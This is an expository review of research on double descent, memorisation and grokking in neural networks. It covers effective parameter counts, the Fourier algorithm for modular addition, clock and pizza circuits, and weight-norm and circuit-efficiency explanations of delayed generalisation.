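In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that part of double descent comes from how researchers count parameters. They re-examined a well-known experiment with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each leaf. The original researchers first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The second fall in error began exactly where they switched from bigger trees to more trees.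 When Curth and colleagues switched earlier, they could move the peak in error or remove it.

Linear regression involves a less obvious switch. With $n$ training points, a model can fit only $n$ independent patterns, and features beyond the $n$-th merely give it better patterns to choose from. Curth and colleagues therefore replaced the raw count with an effective number of parameters. All these models predict a weighted sum of the training labels, with some weight $s_i(x)$ on the label of training example $i$. For a set of $m$ new inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$,

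$$p_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2.$$

With $n$ training examples, a model that copies the label of the single most similar example has $n$ effective parameters, and one that averages the labels of the 100 most similar has $n/100$. The test errors of trees, boosting (a method that adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression all returned to a U shape when plotted against the number of effective parameters.

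Curth and colleagues left the question open for neural networks, because a network's predictions are not simple weighted sums of labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to networks by treating training as a long series of small, nearly linear changes. In networks of increasing width that distinguished cats from dogs, double descent coincided with a growing gap between the effective number of parameters on training images and on new ones. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how complex a trained network's predictions are. Adding weights to a network may still make test error rise and then fall.

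### Does a full model have to generalise?

Morris and colleagues observed double descent by enlarging the dataset instead of the model. Test loss peaked at about the point where the dataset's size in bits reached the model's capacity, then fell. Curth and colleagues' objection has less force against this result, because the model's parameters stayed fixed and the horizontal axis measures information rather than the number of weights.

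Morris and colleagues offer a theory of why generalisation should start when a model reaches capacity. A model with spare capacity can store every item separately. Once it is full, it can lower its loss further only by sharing information between items, for example by storing one grammatical rule in place of a thousand sentences that obey it. In their experiments with real text, unintended memorisation fell once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, whereas in models trained on random strings it stayed level. If the models trained on text had only run out of room, their memorisation would have stayed level too, so some of their capacity must have gone to something more general.

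*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar change inside very small networks. Networks trained on little data stored individual data points, while those trained on plenty of data stored the features from which the data were built. Double descent appeared at the transition between the two.

But Morris and colleagues also found double descent on random strings, where there is nothing to share, so the peak alone isn't evidence of sharing. The likely reason for the peak on random strings is overconfidence. A model that has memorised a small set of them makes confident predictions about new ones and is nearly always wrong, so its test loss rises above 704 bits per string. When the set becomes too large to memorise, the model's predictions become less confident, and test loss can fall back towards 704 without the model having learned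 any rule.

Networks also generalise when they are not full. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division, in which numbers wrap round at a prime, as hours do on a clock. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 questions, and memorising each answer takes about 6.8 bits. At 0.785 bits per weight, a model would need about 55,000 weights to memorise the whole set. Slightly smaller models could answer nearly all the questions held back from training, which fits the idea that lack of room favours learning a rule. But somewhat larger models, with room for every answer, generalised just as quickly. Models consistently memorised first and generalised later only at still larger sizes.

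A network may find a rule before it is full because memorising slows down long before capacity runs out. For random labels, Song and Ye's fitted curve gives about 21 passes through the data to memorise labels that take up 5% of capacity, and about 3,100 for labels that take up half. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) likewise explains double descent as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out a computation.

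A network can learn a rule and still memorise. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed mathematically what happens when most labels follow a rule and the rest are random "facts". A model with far more parameters than it needs for the rule can both learn the rule and memorise the facts. In many of the models they studied, however, the amount of weight decay that gives the best accuracy on new cases makes the model forget some facts. In experiments with photos from CIFAR-10, deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off. Spare capacity here helps a model generalise and memorise, whereas in the theory of Morris and colleagues, generalisation begins when spare capacity runs out.

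Limited capacity therefore seems to be one pressure towards learning general rules, but not necessary for learning them. A larger dataset also makes a rule more useful, because the rule lowers the loss on more items. This advantage grows steadily with the size of the dataset rather than appearing at a threshold.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Morris and colleagues use "grokking" to describe how models begin to generalise when their capacity is full. The word usually refers to generalisation that appears in a single network after long training, but they were comparing separate models trained on datasets of different sizes. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the term.

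## What changes inside a network when it generalises late?

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported grokking in small transformers trained to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, where 0 comes after 96, dividing 3 by 2 gives 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The division table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 50 comes after 49, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the entries. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku.

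Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get close to perfect. The loss on held-back entries rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. Anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Power and colleagues left weight decay out of that run to show how late generalisation can begin, but they used it in most of their other experiments. On a different table, of the results of combining rearrangements of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Shrinking the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less.

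The share of the table used for training matters just as much. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the rearrangement table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, so a long delay is typical of networks that have only just enough data to find the rule. For one complicated formula, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

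### The Fourier algorithm

Accuracy curves show when a network generalises, but not what changes inside it. To find that out, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that one network had learned. Their main example was a single-layer transformer trained with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. It fitted the training pairs early but generalised only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

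The algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the network places the number $a$ at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/p$. It does so through its embedding, the list of values with which it represents each number, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and passing $p$ amounts to going once round the circle. The attention and MLP layers carry out the addition with the standard identities

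$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

The last part of the network compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

In the real network each frequency also has its own strength. When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine in the sum equals 1, its maximum.

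Take $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$. The sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. At frequency $k=1$, the right answer scores $\cos(2\pi\times 7/7)=1$, while $c=3$ scores $\cos(2\pi\times 6/7)$, or about 0.62. Adding a second frequency, $k=2$, separates them further:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
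| Score with $k=1$ and $k=2$ | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency the right answer leads by 0.38, and with two it leads by 1.60. The extra frequencies matter more for a larger modulus. With $p=113$, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. But a wrong answer that scores almost as high at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2.

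A network needs only a few frequencies, even for large tables. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that if a network's frequencies are random, the number it needs for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They counted the frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli and found the same logarithmic growth.

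### Removing parts of the network

A clear pattern in a network's weights may have no effect on its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran ablations, in which they deleted part of the computation and measured how much worse the network performed.

The network's output scores were broken down into waves of different frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting all the other components lowered it by 70%, so the network didn't need anything outside those five frequencies. The improvement made no practical difference to the answers, because the original loss was already tiny, about 0.00000024.

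The algorithm implies that the output should depend on only ten combinations of the MLP layer's 512 units, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers kept those ten combinations and discarded the rest, the loss halved. When they discarded the ten and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). In another test, they replaced the output of each of 433 units with a simple formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%.

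These tests support the algorithm much better than the resemblance between the weights and a set of waves could alone.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for traces of it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily while test accuracy appears stuck.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output scores. It falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It should be low in a network that has memorised its training pairs, because the patterns behind memorised answers should spread over all frequencies and so rely little on the key five. Excluded loss should then rise as the network comes to depend on the general algorithm.

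| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the circuit that adds angles grew, and the network increasingly relied on it to answer the training pairs. This change was not visible in the training or test loss. Test accuracy did not rise sharply until the clean-up phase, when most of the circuit was already in place.

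Memorising and generalising circuits therefore coexisted for much of training. Early in circuit formation, the network could still answer its training pairs correctly without the key frequencies, while its answers using only those frequencies had already begun to improve. These two measures separate the circuits only approximately, since the key frequencies could contain some memorised information. Still, both changed as expected if the network shifted gradually from memorising to generalising, and Nanda and colleagues found similar results in other small transformers and on several other algorithmic tasks.

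The new circuit probably did not improve the answers to unseen pairs straight away because the memorising weights interfered with it. These weights raise the score of the right answer for training pairs, but for unseen pairs they add amounts to the candidates' scores that are unrelated to which answer is right. Suppose that this gives a wrong answer a lead of 3 points, and that the general circuit's contribution to the right answer grows steadily from 0 to 5 points. The network answers wrongly until that contribution passes 3 points, and correctly from then on. If the interference is about equally strong for most unseen pairs, most of their answers will become correct at about the same time, so accuracy will jump even though the circuit has grown steadily. Shrinking the memorising weights during clean-up also helps, because it reduces the wrong answer's lead.

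The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during clean-up, which suggests that weight decay drove both. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on training. However, Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, so grokking doesn't always require it. Why a network ends up using the general circuit therefore depends as much on training as on the circuit itself.

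Progress measures of this kind have a practical limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier copies. Computing restricted loss at epoch 2,000, for example, required knowing which five frequencies the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

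Generalising late also seems to make little difference to a network's final performance. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) describes networks that either grokked or learned steadily, depending only on a multiplier applied to their weights. On a task based on the Ising model of magnetism, the two kinds of training reached final test accuracies and losses within a few per cent of each other in most runs.

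### Clock or pizza?

One way to add numbers arranged on a circle is to add their angles, as on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks seem to use another method. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention with attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds of network arranged the numbers on circles, but the outputs of the second kind did not fit the formula for adding angles.

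In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the pizza the midpoint lies in. The score becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

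The first factor, which is new, makes the output less certain when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. In the example with $p=7$ and $k=1$, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, while the pizza formula gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3. A network can make up for this by combining several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

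When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The clock formula requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza formula needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily. As they turned the attention up from constant to normal, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect test accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that formed clean circles, and among deeper ones only 6 to 12% did.

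McCracken and colleagues later argued that clock and pizza are versions of a single procedure that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to that theorem, two remainders can identify a number within a range. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the network chooses the candidate that belongs to every group.

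In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of trained networks, treating all the units that share a frequency as one group. They found that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention had almost the same internal geometry, a pizza-like disc. They found the disc even in a trained "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

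Part of this dispute is about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly a network's final scores depend on the distance between the inputs, and two networks can differ in this even when they share a geometry at one layer. The newer experiments also used 90% of the table for training, so they show what solutions networks reach, not how late generalisation comes about. Neither side disputes that networks like the one Nanda and colleagues analysed represent the numbers as waves at a few frequencies.

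### How reliably does grokking occur?

Many accounts of grokking rest on a few training runs, but runs that differ only in their random starting weights can turn out very differently. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained five copies of a two-layer network on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Four of them reached 99% test accuracy 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps after fitting their training data. The fifth had not reached it after 400,000 steps. Four-layer networks with the same settings failed in all five runs. All five succeeded with a wider network, larger steps and weaker weight decay, so the earlier failures did not show that four-layer networks cannot grok.

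In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) used a transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times and to test on every possible input. One task was addition modulo 10, which has 100 possible input pairs. When trained on 80% of these pairs, the network generalised in 2 of 10 runs without weight decay, in 9 of 10 with a weight decay of 0.1, and in none with a weight decay of 1.

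Ootani then changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the last digits. In 49 of 300 matched pairs of runs, this changed whether the network generalised. The overall rate hardly moved, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome in 19 of 100 pairs, again with almost no effect on the total. Ootani had earlier suspected from single runs that graphics processors suppress grokking, but the larger experiment refuted this.

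These runs, however, are imperfect examples of grokking, because training accuracy was only briefly ahead of test accuracy, without the long interval that Power and colleagues observed. Ootani also counted a run as a success when its test accuracy reached 70%. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a tiny network generalises than about how long it takes to do so. The networks also did not place the digits on the circle that Nanda and colleagues found, perhaps because they represent each digit with only 16 values.

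A follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026), repeated some of the tests at three sizes, with about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights. With weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, every network learned to add modulo 10. With weight decay of 0.01, the number that learned it in the time allowed fell from 10 of 12 at the smallest size to 1 of 12 at the largest. So grokking can be quite dependable under good settings, and is unpredictable mostly near the edge of the range of settings where it happens.

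The follow-up also separates errors caused by the network from errors caused by gaps in its training data. If the training set leaves out a whole row of the addition table, it contains nothing about how one of the digits behaves in that position, so any learner could only guess the row's entries. Because the tables are small, Ootani could calculate the best accuracy any learner could expect, which was 71% with one row missing and 14% with three. In 144 runs across the three sizes, no network exceeded its limit by more than chance would allow.

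### Has the network settled when test accuracy jumps?

In Nanda and colleagues' network, clean-up continued for thousands of epochs after test accuracy began to rise. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) shows that measuring a network when test accuracy jumps can give a misleading picture of its final solution.

Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions that it uses. If $\sigma_i$ is the strength of direction $i$, then

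$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\right),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The effective rank is 10 when ten directions are equally strong, and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. A network that represents numbers with a few waves should have a low effective rank, since each wave needs only two directions.

In small networks without attention, trained on addition modulo 59, the effective rank was often still high when test accuracy first reached 90%. In the networks that generalised fastest, it was about 50 at that point and fell to about 7 with further training. The fall typically ended around 18,000 steps later, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. Networks with similar effective ranks when they first generalise can also end up with very different ones. Under two similar settings for the size of the weights, the effective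 rank was 46 and 48 when accuracy reached 90%, but much later it was 42 and 12.

How far the embedding lags behind depends on the architecture. In transformers trained until they settled, the effective rank at the jump was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Adding LayerNorm, a common component that rescales a network's internal values to a standard size, made the lag longer. By the time it generalised, a transformer without LayerNorm had completed 87% of the fall in effective rank, compared with 25% for one with it, although this comparison used few runs. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had no LayerNorm, so its embedding may have been closer to its final form at the jump than that of many other networks.

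Generalisation doesn't always last. Truong cites experiments by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy could fall back to chance when training continued far beyond grokking, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

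## Why is generalisation delayed, and what sets the length of the delay?

A network that has fitted its training data has almost no errors left to correct. An explanation of grokking therefore has to identify what keeps changing the weights and why that change is so slow. Researchers have proposed several answers, mostly based on different tasks and training settings.

### Circuit efficiency

Even when a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers. Higher scores normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces higher scores from the same weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can still reduce the sum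 of the loss and the weight-decay penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

Generalisation is delayed only if the general circuit is also slower to learn than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables. One gave correct answers on all inputs and the other only on the training data, and training changed only how strongly the model used each. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the model grokked. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss.

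Memorising should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because a memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new example, while a general circuit already covers it. To measure this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise, and others on enough of the addition table modulo 113 that they relied almost entirely on the wave-based algorithm. With more data, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same scores, but the general networks did not. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than generalising below some critical dataset size.

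This led to the prediction that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it then trains on a subset smaller than the critical size. Nobody had reported this before Varma and colleagues observed it and named it ungrokking. Networks trained on the whole table kept their test accuracy when training continued on a large enough subset, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the subset was smaller. This happened at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, also as predicted. A network can therefore lose a general skill when most of the examples that supported it are withdrawn, even if no new examples are added.

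The evidence for "semi-grokking", a late rise to only partial test accuracy, is weaker. Under the theory, it can happen near the critical size but doesn't have to. In 200 runs, each trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the table's 12,769 pairs, at least six ended with partial test accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more training.

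Ungrokking strongly supports the idea that efficiency determines which circuit a network ends up using, but it explains much less about timing. Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. They also acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay, although networks sometimes grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

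### The size of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to weights that are too large. They fixed the weight norm at a series of values and minimised the training loss at each. Plotted against the norm, training loss forms an L, high for very small weights and close to zero beyond a certain point, while test loss forms a U, lowest in a middle range. A network that starts above this range soon fits its training data, and then little besides weight decay shrinks its weights towards the range.

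Each step of weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of every weight, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Shrinking the norm from $w_0$ to $w_c$ therefore takes about

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait, while doubling the starting weights only adds $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking outside arithmetic. A network that classified handwritten digits grokked when they cut its training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged its starting weights. A network that judged film reviews, with starting weights six times the normal size, fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. The delays were less dramatic than in modular arithmetic, where networks grok even from ordinary starting weights. Liu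 and colleagues argue that this is because memorising an arithmetic table with a poor representation of the numbers makes the weights grow during training.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, developed the same idea into a formula for the time between memorising and generalising. Up to constant factors,

$$T_{\text{generalise}}-T_{\text{memorise}}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{memorise}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{generalise}}\rVert^2},$$

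where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm at each stage and $\gamma$, which is at least $\eta\lambda$, is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. In 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay, step size and the ratio of the norms much as the formula says. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were wrong by 35% on average. The proof is less secure than the fit, because it treats the network as almost linear. By the paper's own estimate, that formally requires a width well above 2,000, and the experiments used 128.

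Manir and Rupa provide an independent check. They varied the weight decay of four-layer networks on addition modulo 97, with three runs at each setting. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, the last column should be constant:

| Weight decay | Average delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 25,333 | 25 |

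It nearly is. With a weight decay of 0.00001, no network generalised within 400,000 steps, which is consistent with an expected wait of over two million. With 0.002, no network could fit its training data. The transformers were less regular, with average delays of 44,000 steps at a weight decay of 1, 65,333 at 2 and 24,000 at 5.

The delay depends on more than weight decay and step size. Manir and Rupa also compared two activation functions, the formulas that determine how strongly a unit responds to its input. With the same weight decay and step size, a network with GELU units generalised after 54,000 steps and one with ReLU units after 180,000, at almost the same weight norm. They report a 6.9-fold difference, but that figure uses a GELU network with twice the weight decay. Each result comes from a single run, and delays vary a lot between runs.

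In all of this work the norm fell as the network generalised, so the falling norm could be a cause of generalisation or a by-product. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which. They first measured the norm at which small networks normally generalised on addition modulo 59. Then they trained matching networks and, once these had memorised their data, rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

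The networks generalised at every norm tested. At the smallest step size, the median delay was 1,492 steps at 85% of the usual norm, 4,077 at 100%, 13,426 at 115% and 27,925 at 130%. Up to about 125%, each additional 15 percentage points roughly tripled the delay. An eightfold change in step size changed it by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. At the smallest step size, no network held at 130% generalised within 20,000 steps, and the researchers had earlier concluded from runs of that length that a high norm prevents grokking. Longer runs showed that a high norm only delays grokking.

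The weight norm affects when a network generalises, but the network doesn't have to reach a particular norm first. Constraining the norm also doesn't have much effect unless the constraint is sustained. Rescaling the weights once changed the delay by no more than about 15%, and small starting weights gave no advantage because training soon brought the norm back up. In one of Liu and colleagues' toy problems, by contrast, networks with small starting weights always generalised quickly.

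LayerNorm limits how widely the result applies. Its rescaling cancels changes in the size of the weights before it, and in a transformer with LayerNorm, the total weight norm no longer governed the delay. Truong and colleagues also list results that count against the norm as a general explanation. Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour other properties, such as few non-zero weights.

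### From fixed features to learned ones

Other explanations concern features, the internal quantities that a network computes from its input and then combines into an answer. In lazy training, the weights move so little that these features barely change, and the network behaves like a linear model built on the random features it started with. Later in training, the features may adapt to the task.

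Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, summarises the explanation by Kumar and colleagues (2024). If the initial features suit the task badly, the network first fits its training data with them and generalises only after they have changed. The length of the delay depends on how poorly the initial features match the task and how fast they change. Delayed generalisation also requires a dataset large enough for the network to learn useful features eventually, but small enough for it to reduce its training loss first without them. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with ordinary gradient descent and no weight decay, a case that the accounts based on efficiency and weight norm do not cover.

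Lyu and colleagues (2024) connect the shift to weight size. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes their result as showing that a network with large starting weights and weak weight decay first behaves like a model with fixed features and later moves towards a solution with small weights. The result does not quite prove grokking, because it guarantees only that training reaches a point satisfying certain conditions for a best solution, and such a point need not be the best (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026, *To Grok Grokking*).

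### A proof in ridge regression

Xu and colleagues proved that a much simpler model, ridge regression, can fit its training data early, generalise poorly for a long time and eventually generalise well. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which acts as weight decay. Its features never change, so the model cannot learn better ones.

The proof applies when the model has many more features than training examples, so some combinations of weights don't affect its answers on the training examples. Training quickly corrects the combinations that do affect those answers. The rest keep their random starting values until weight decay removes them, and until then they cause errors on new examples.

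The simplest case has a right answer of 0 for every input, so every weight should be 0. Suppose that a model has two weights and that the second feature happens to be 0 in all the training examples. The training data then constrain only the first weight. Let $\kappa$ be the curvature for that weight, which is how sharply the training loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. One step of gradient descent multiplies the two weights by

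$$1-\eta(\kappa+\lambda)\quad\text{(constrained)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\eta\lambda\quad\text{(free)}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, weight decay of 0.01 and curvature of 1, these factors are 0.9899 and 0.9999. The training example has features (1, 0) and the new example has features (1, 1). If both weights start at 1, the model's output changes as follows.

| Step | Constrained weight | Free weight | Output on training example | Output on new example |
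|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 454 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 0.37 | about 0 | 0.37 |
| 46,049 | about 0 | 0.01 | about 0 | 0.01 |

The error in the constrained weight shrinks a hundredfold in roughly 450 steps, and the error in the free weight takes about 46,000. The ratio of these times is close to $(\kappa+\lambda)/\lambda$, which is 101 here. Reducing the weight decay tenfold would make the free weight take ten times longer and hardly change the time for the constrained weight.

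In this example, weight decay happens to pull the free weight towards exactly the right value. Xu and colleagues also proved that grokking occurs for any target the model's features can express, given enough examples, even more features than examples, and weak enough weight decay. Their experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 features matched the predicted dependence on weight decay and starting weights, and two-layer neural networks showed similar trends.

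The proof establishes that grokking requires neither depth nor feature learning, but it covers a different process from the one in modular addition. The ridge model improves late as the remnants of its random initial weights decay, whereas the addition network improves by building a new circuit. A ridge model that started with all its weights at 0 would reach essentially the same final solution without the long delay.

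### Delays that weight decay cannot explain

Several networks have grokked without weight decay, including the division network that Power and colleagues trained and a network in *Omnigrok* that predicted a property of molecules. Something other than weight decay must have kept changing these networks' weights.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, identify one such process in a linear classifier. The classifier's weights set the direction of the boundary between two classes, and another number, the bias, shifts it sideways. In their setting, the best boundary has no shift. As training continues, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. If most of these belong to one class, they change the bias and so push the boundary away from its best position.

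The boundary's displacement is the bias divided by the weight norm, so the boundary moves back as the norm grows. This is slow because the norm grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Once the bias has settled, going from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 roughly doubles the norm and halves the displacement. Here generalisation improves as the weights get larger, the reverse of what happens in *Omnigrok*. The effect on accuracy may be small in ordinary data. Leon, describing closely related work by Das and colleagues, notes that this shift produces grokking only when many test examples lie close to the boundary.

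Numerical precision may explain why some networks without weight decay never grok. According to Xu and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute these failures to rounding errors that they call softmax collapse. Softmax is the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Without weight decay, the scores of the right answers can keep growing until the computer can no longer register the probability of a wrong one. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the right answer's score leads by about 17, the recorded loss on that example can be exactly zero, and the example stops contributing to training.

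This is an account of why a network fails to generalise, not why it generalises late. But it does suggest that weight decay also keeps the scores small enough for the computer to detect the remaining loss. A network that seems to need weight decay to grok may need it partly for that reason.

### Fitting, learning and generalising

Gning and Dohmatob separate three events that accuracy curves tend to blur: fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and reaching high test accuracy. In their model, each example has one core feature that always reveals the right label but is weak, with strength $\varepsilon$. It also has many noise features that say nothing about the label but, by chance, help to fit the training examples. The prediction is

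$$f(x)=u\,v\,x_{\text{core}}+w_1z_1+\cdots+w_dz_d,$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_d$ are the noise features and $u$, $v$ and the $w$'s are weights. The model quickly reaches high training accuracy with the help of the noise features. It learns the core feature slowly because the signal is weak and because $u$ and $v$ multiply each other, so that while one is small the other grows slowly.

Test accuracy depends on the ratio between the core contribution, $\theta=\varepsilon uv$, and the norm of the noise weights:

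$$\text{test accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(r)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $r$. For 95% accuracy, the core contribution has to be 1.645 times the norm of the noise weights. With 400 training examples, 360 noise features and no weight decay, the theory implies that $\theta$ must reach about 83% of its full value first. With 395 noise features it must reach about 94%. The model can thus have learned most of the useful feature while the remaining noise still keeps test accuracy below the target.

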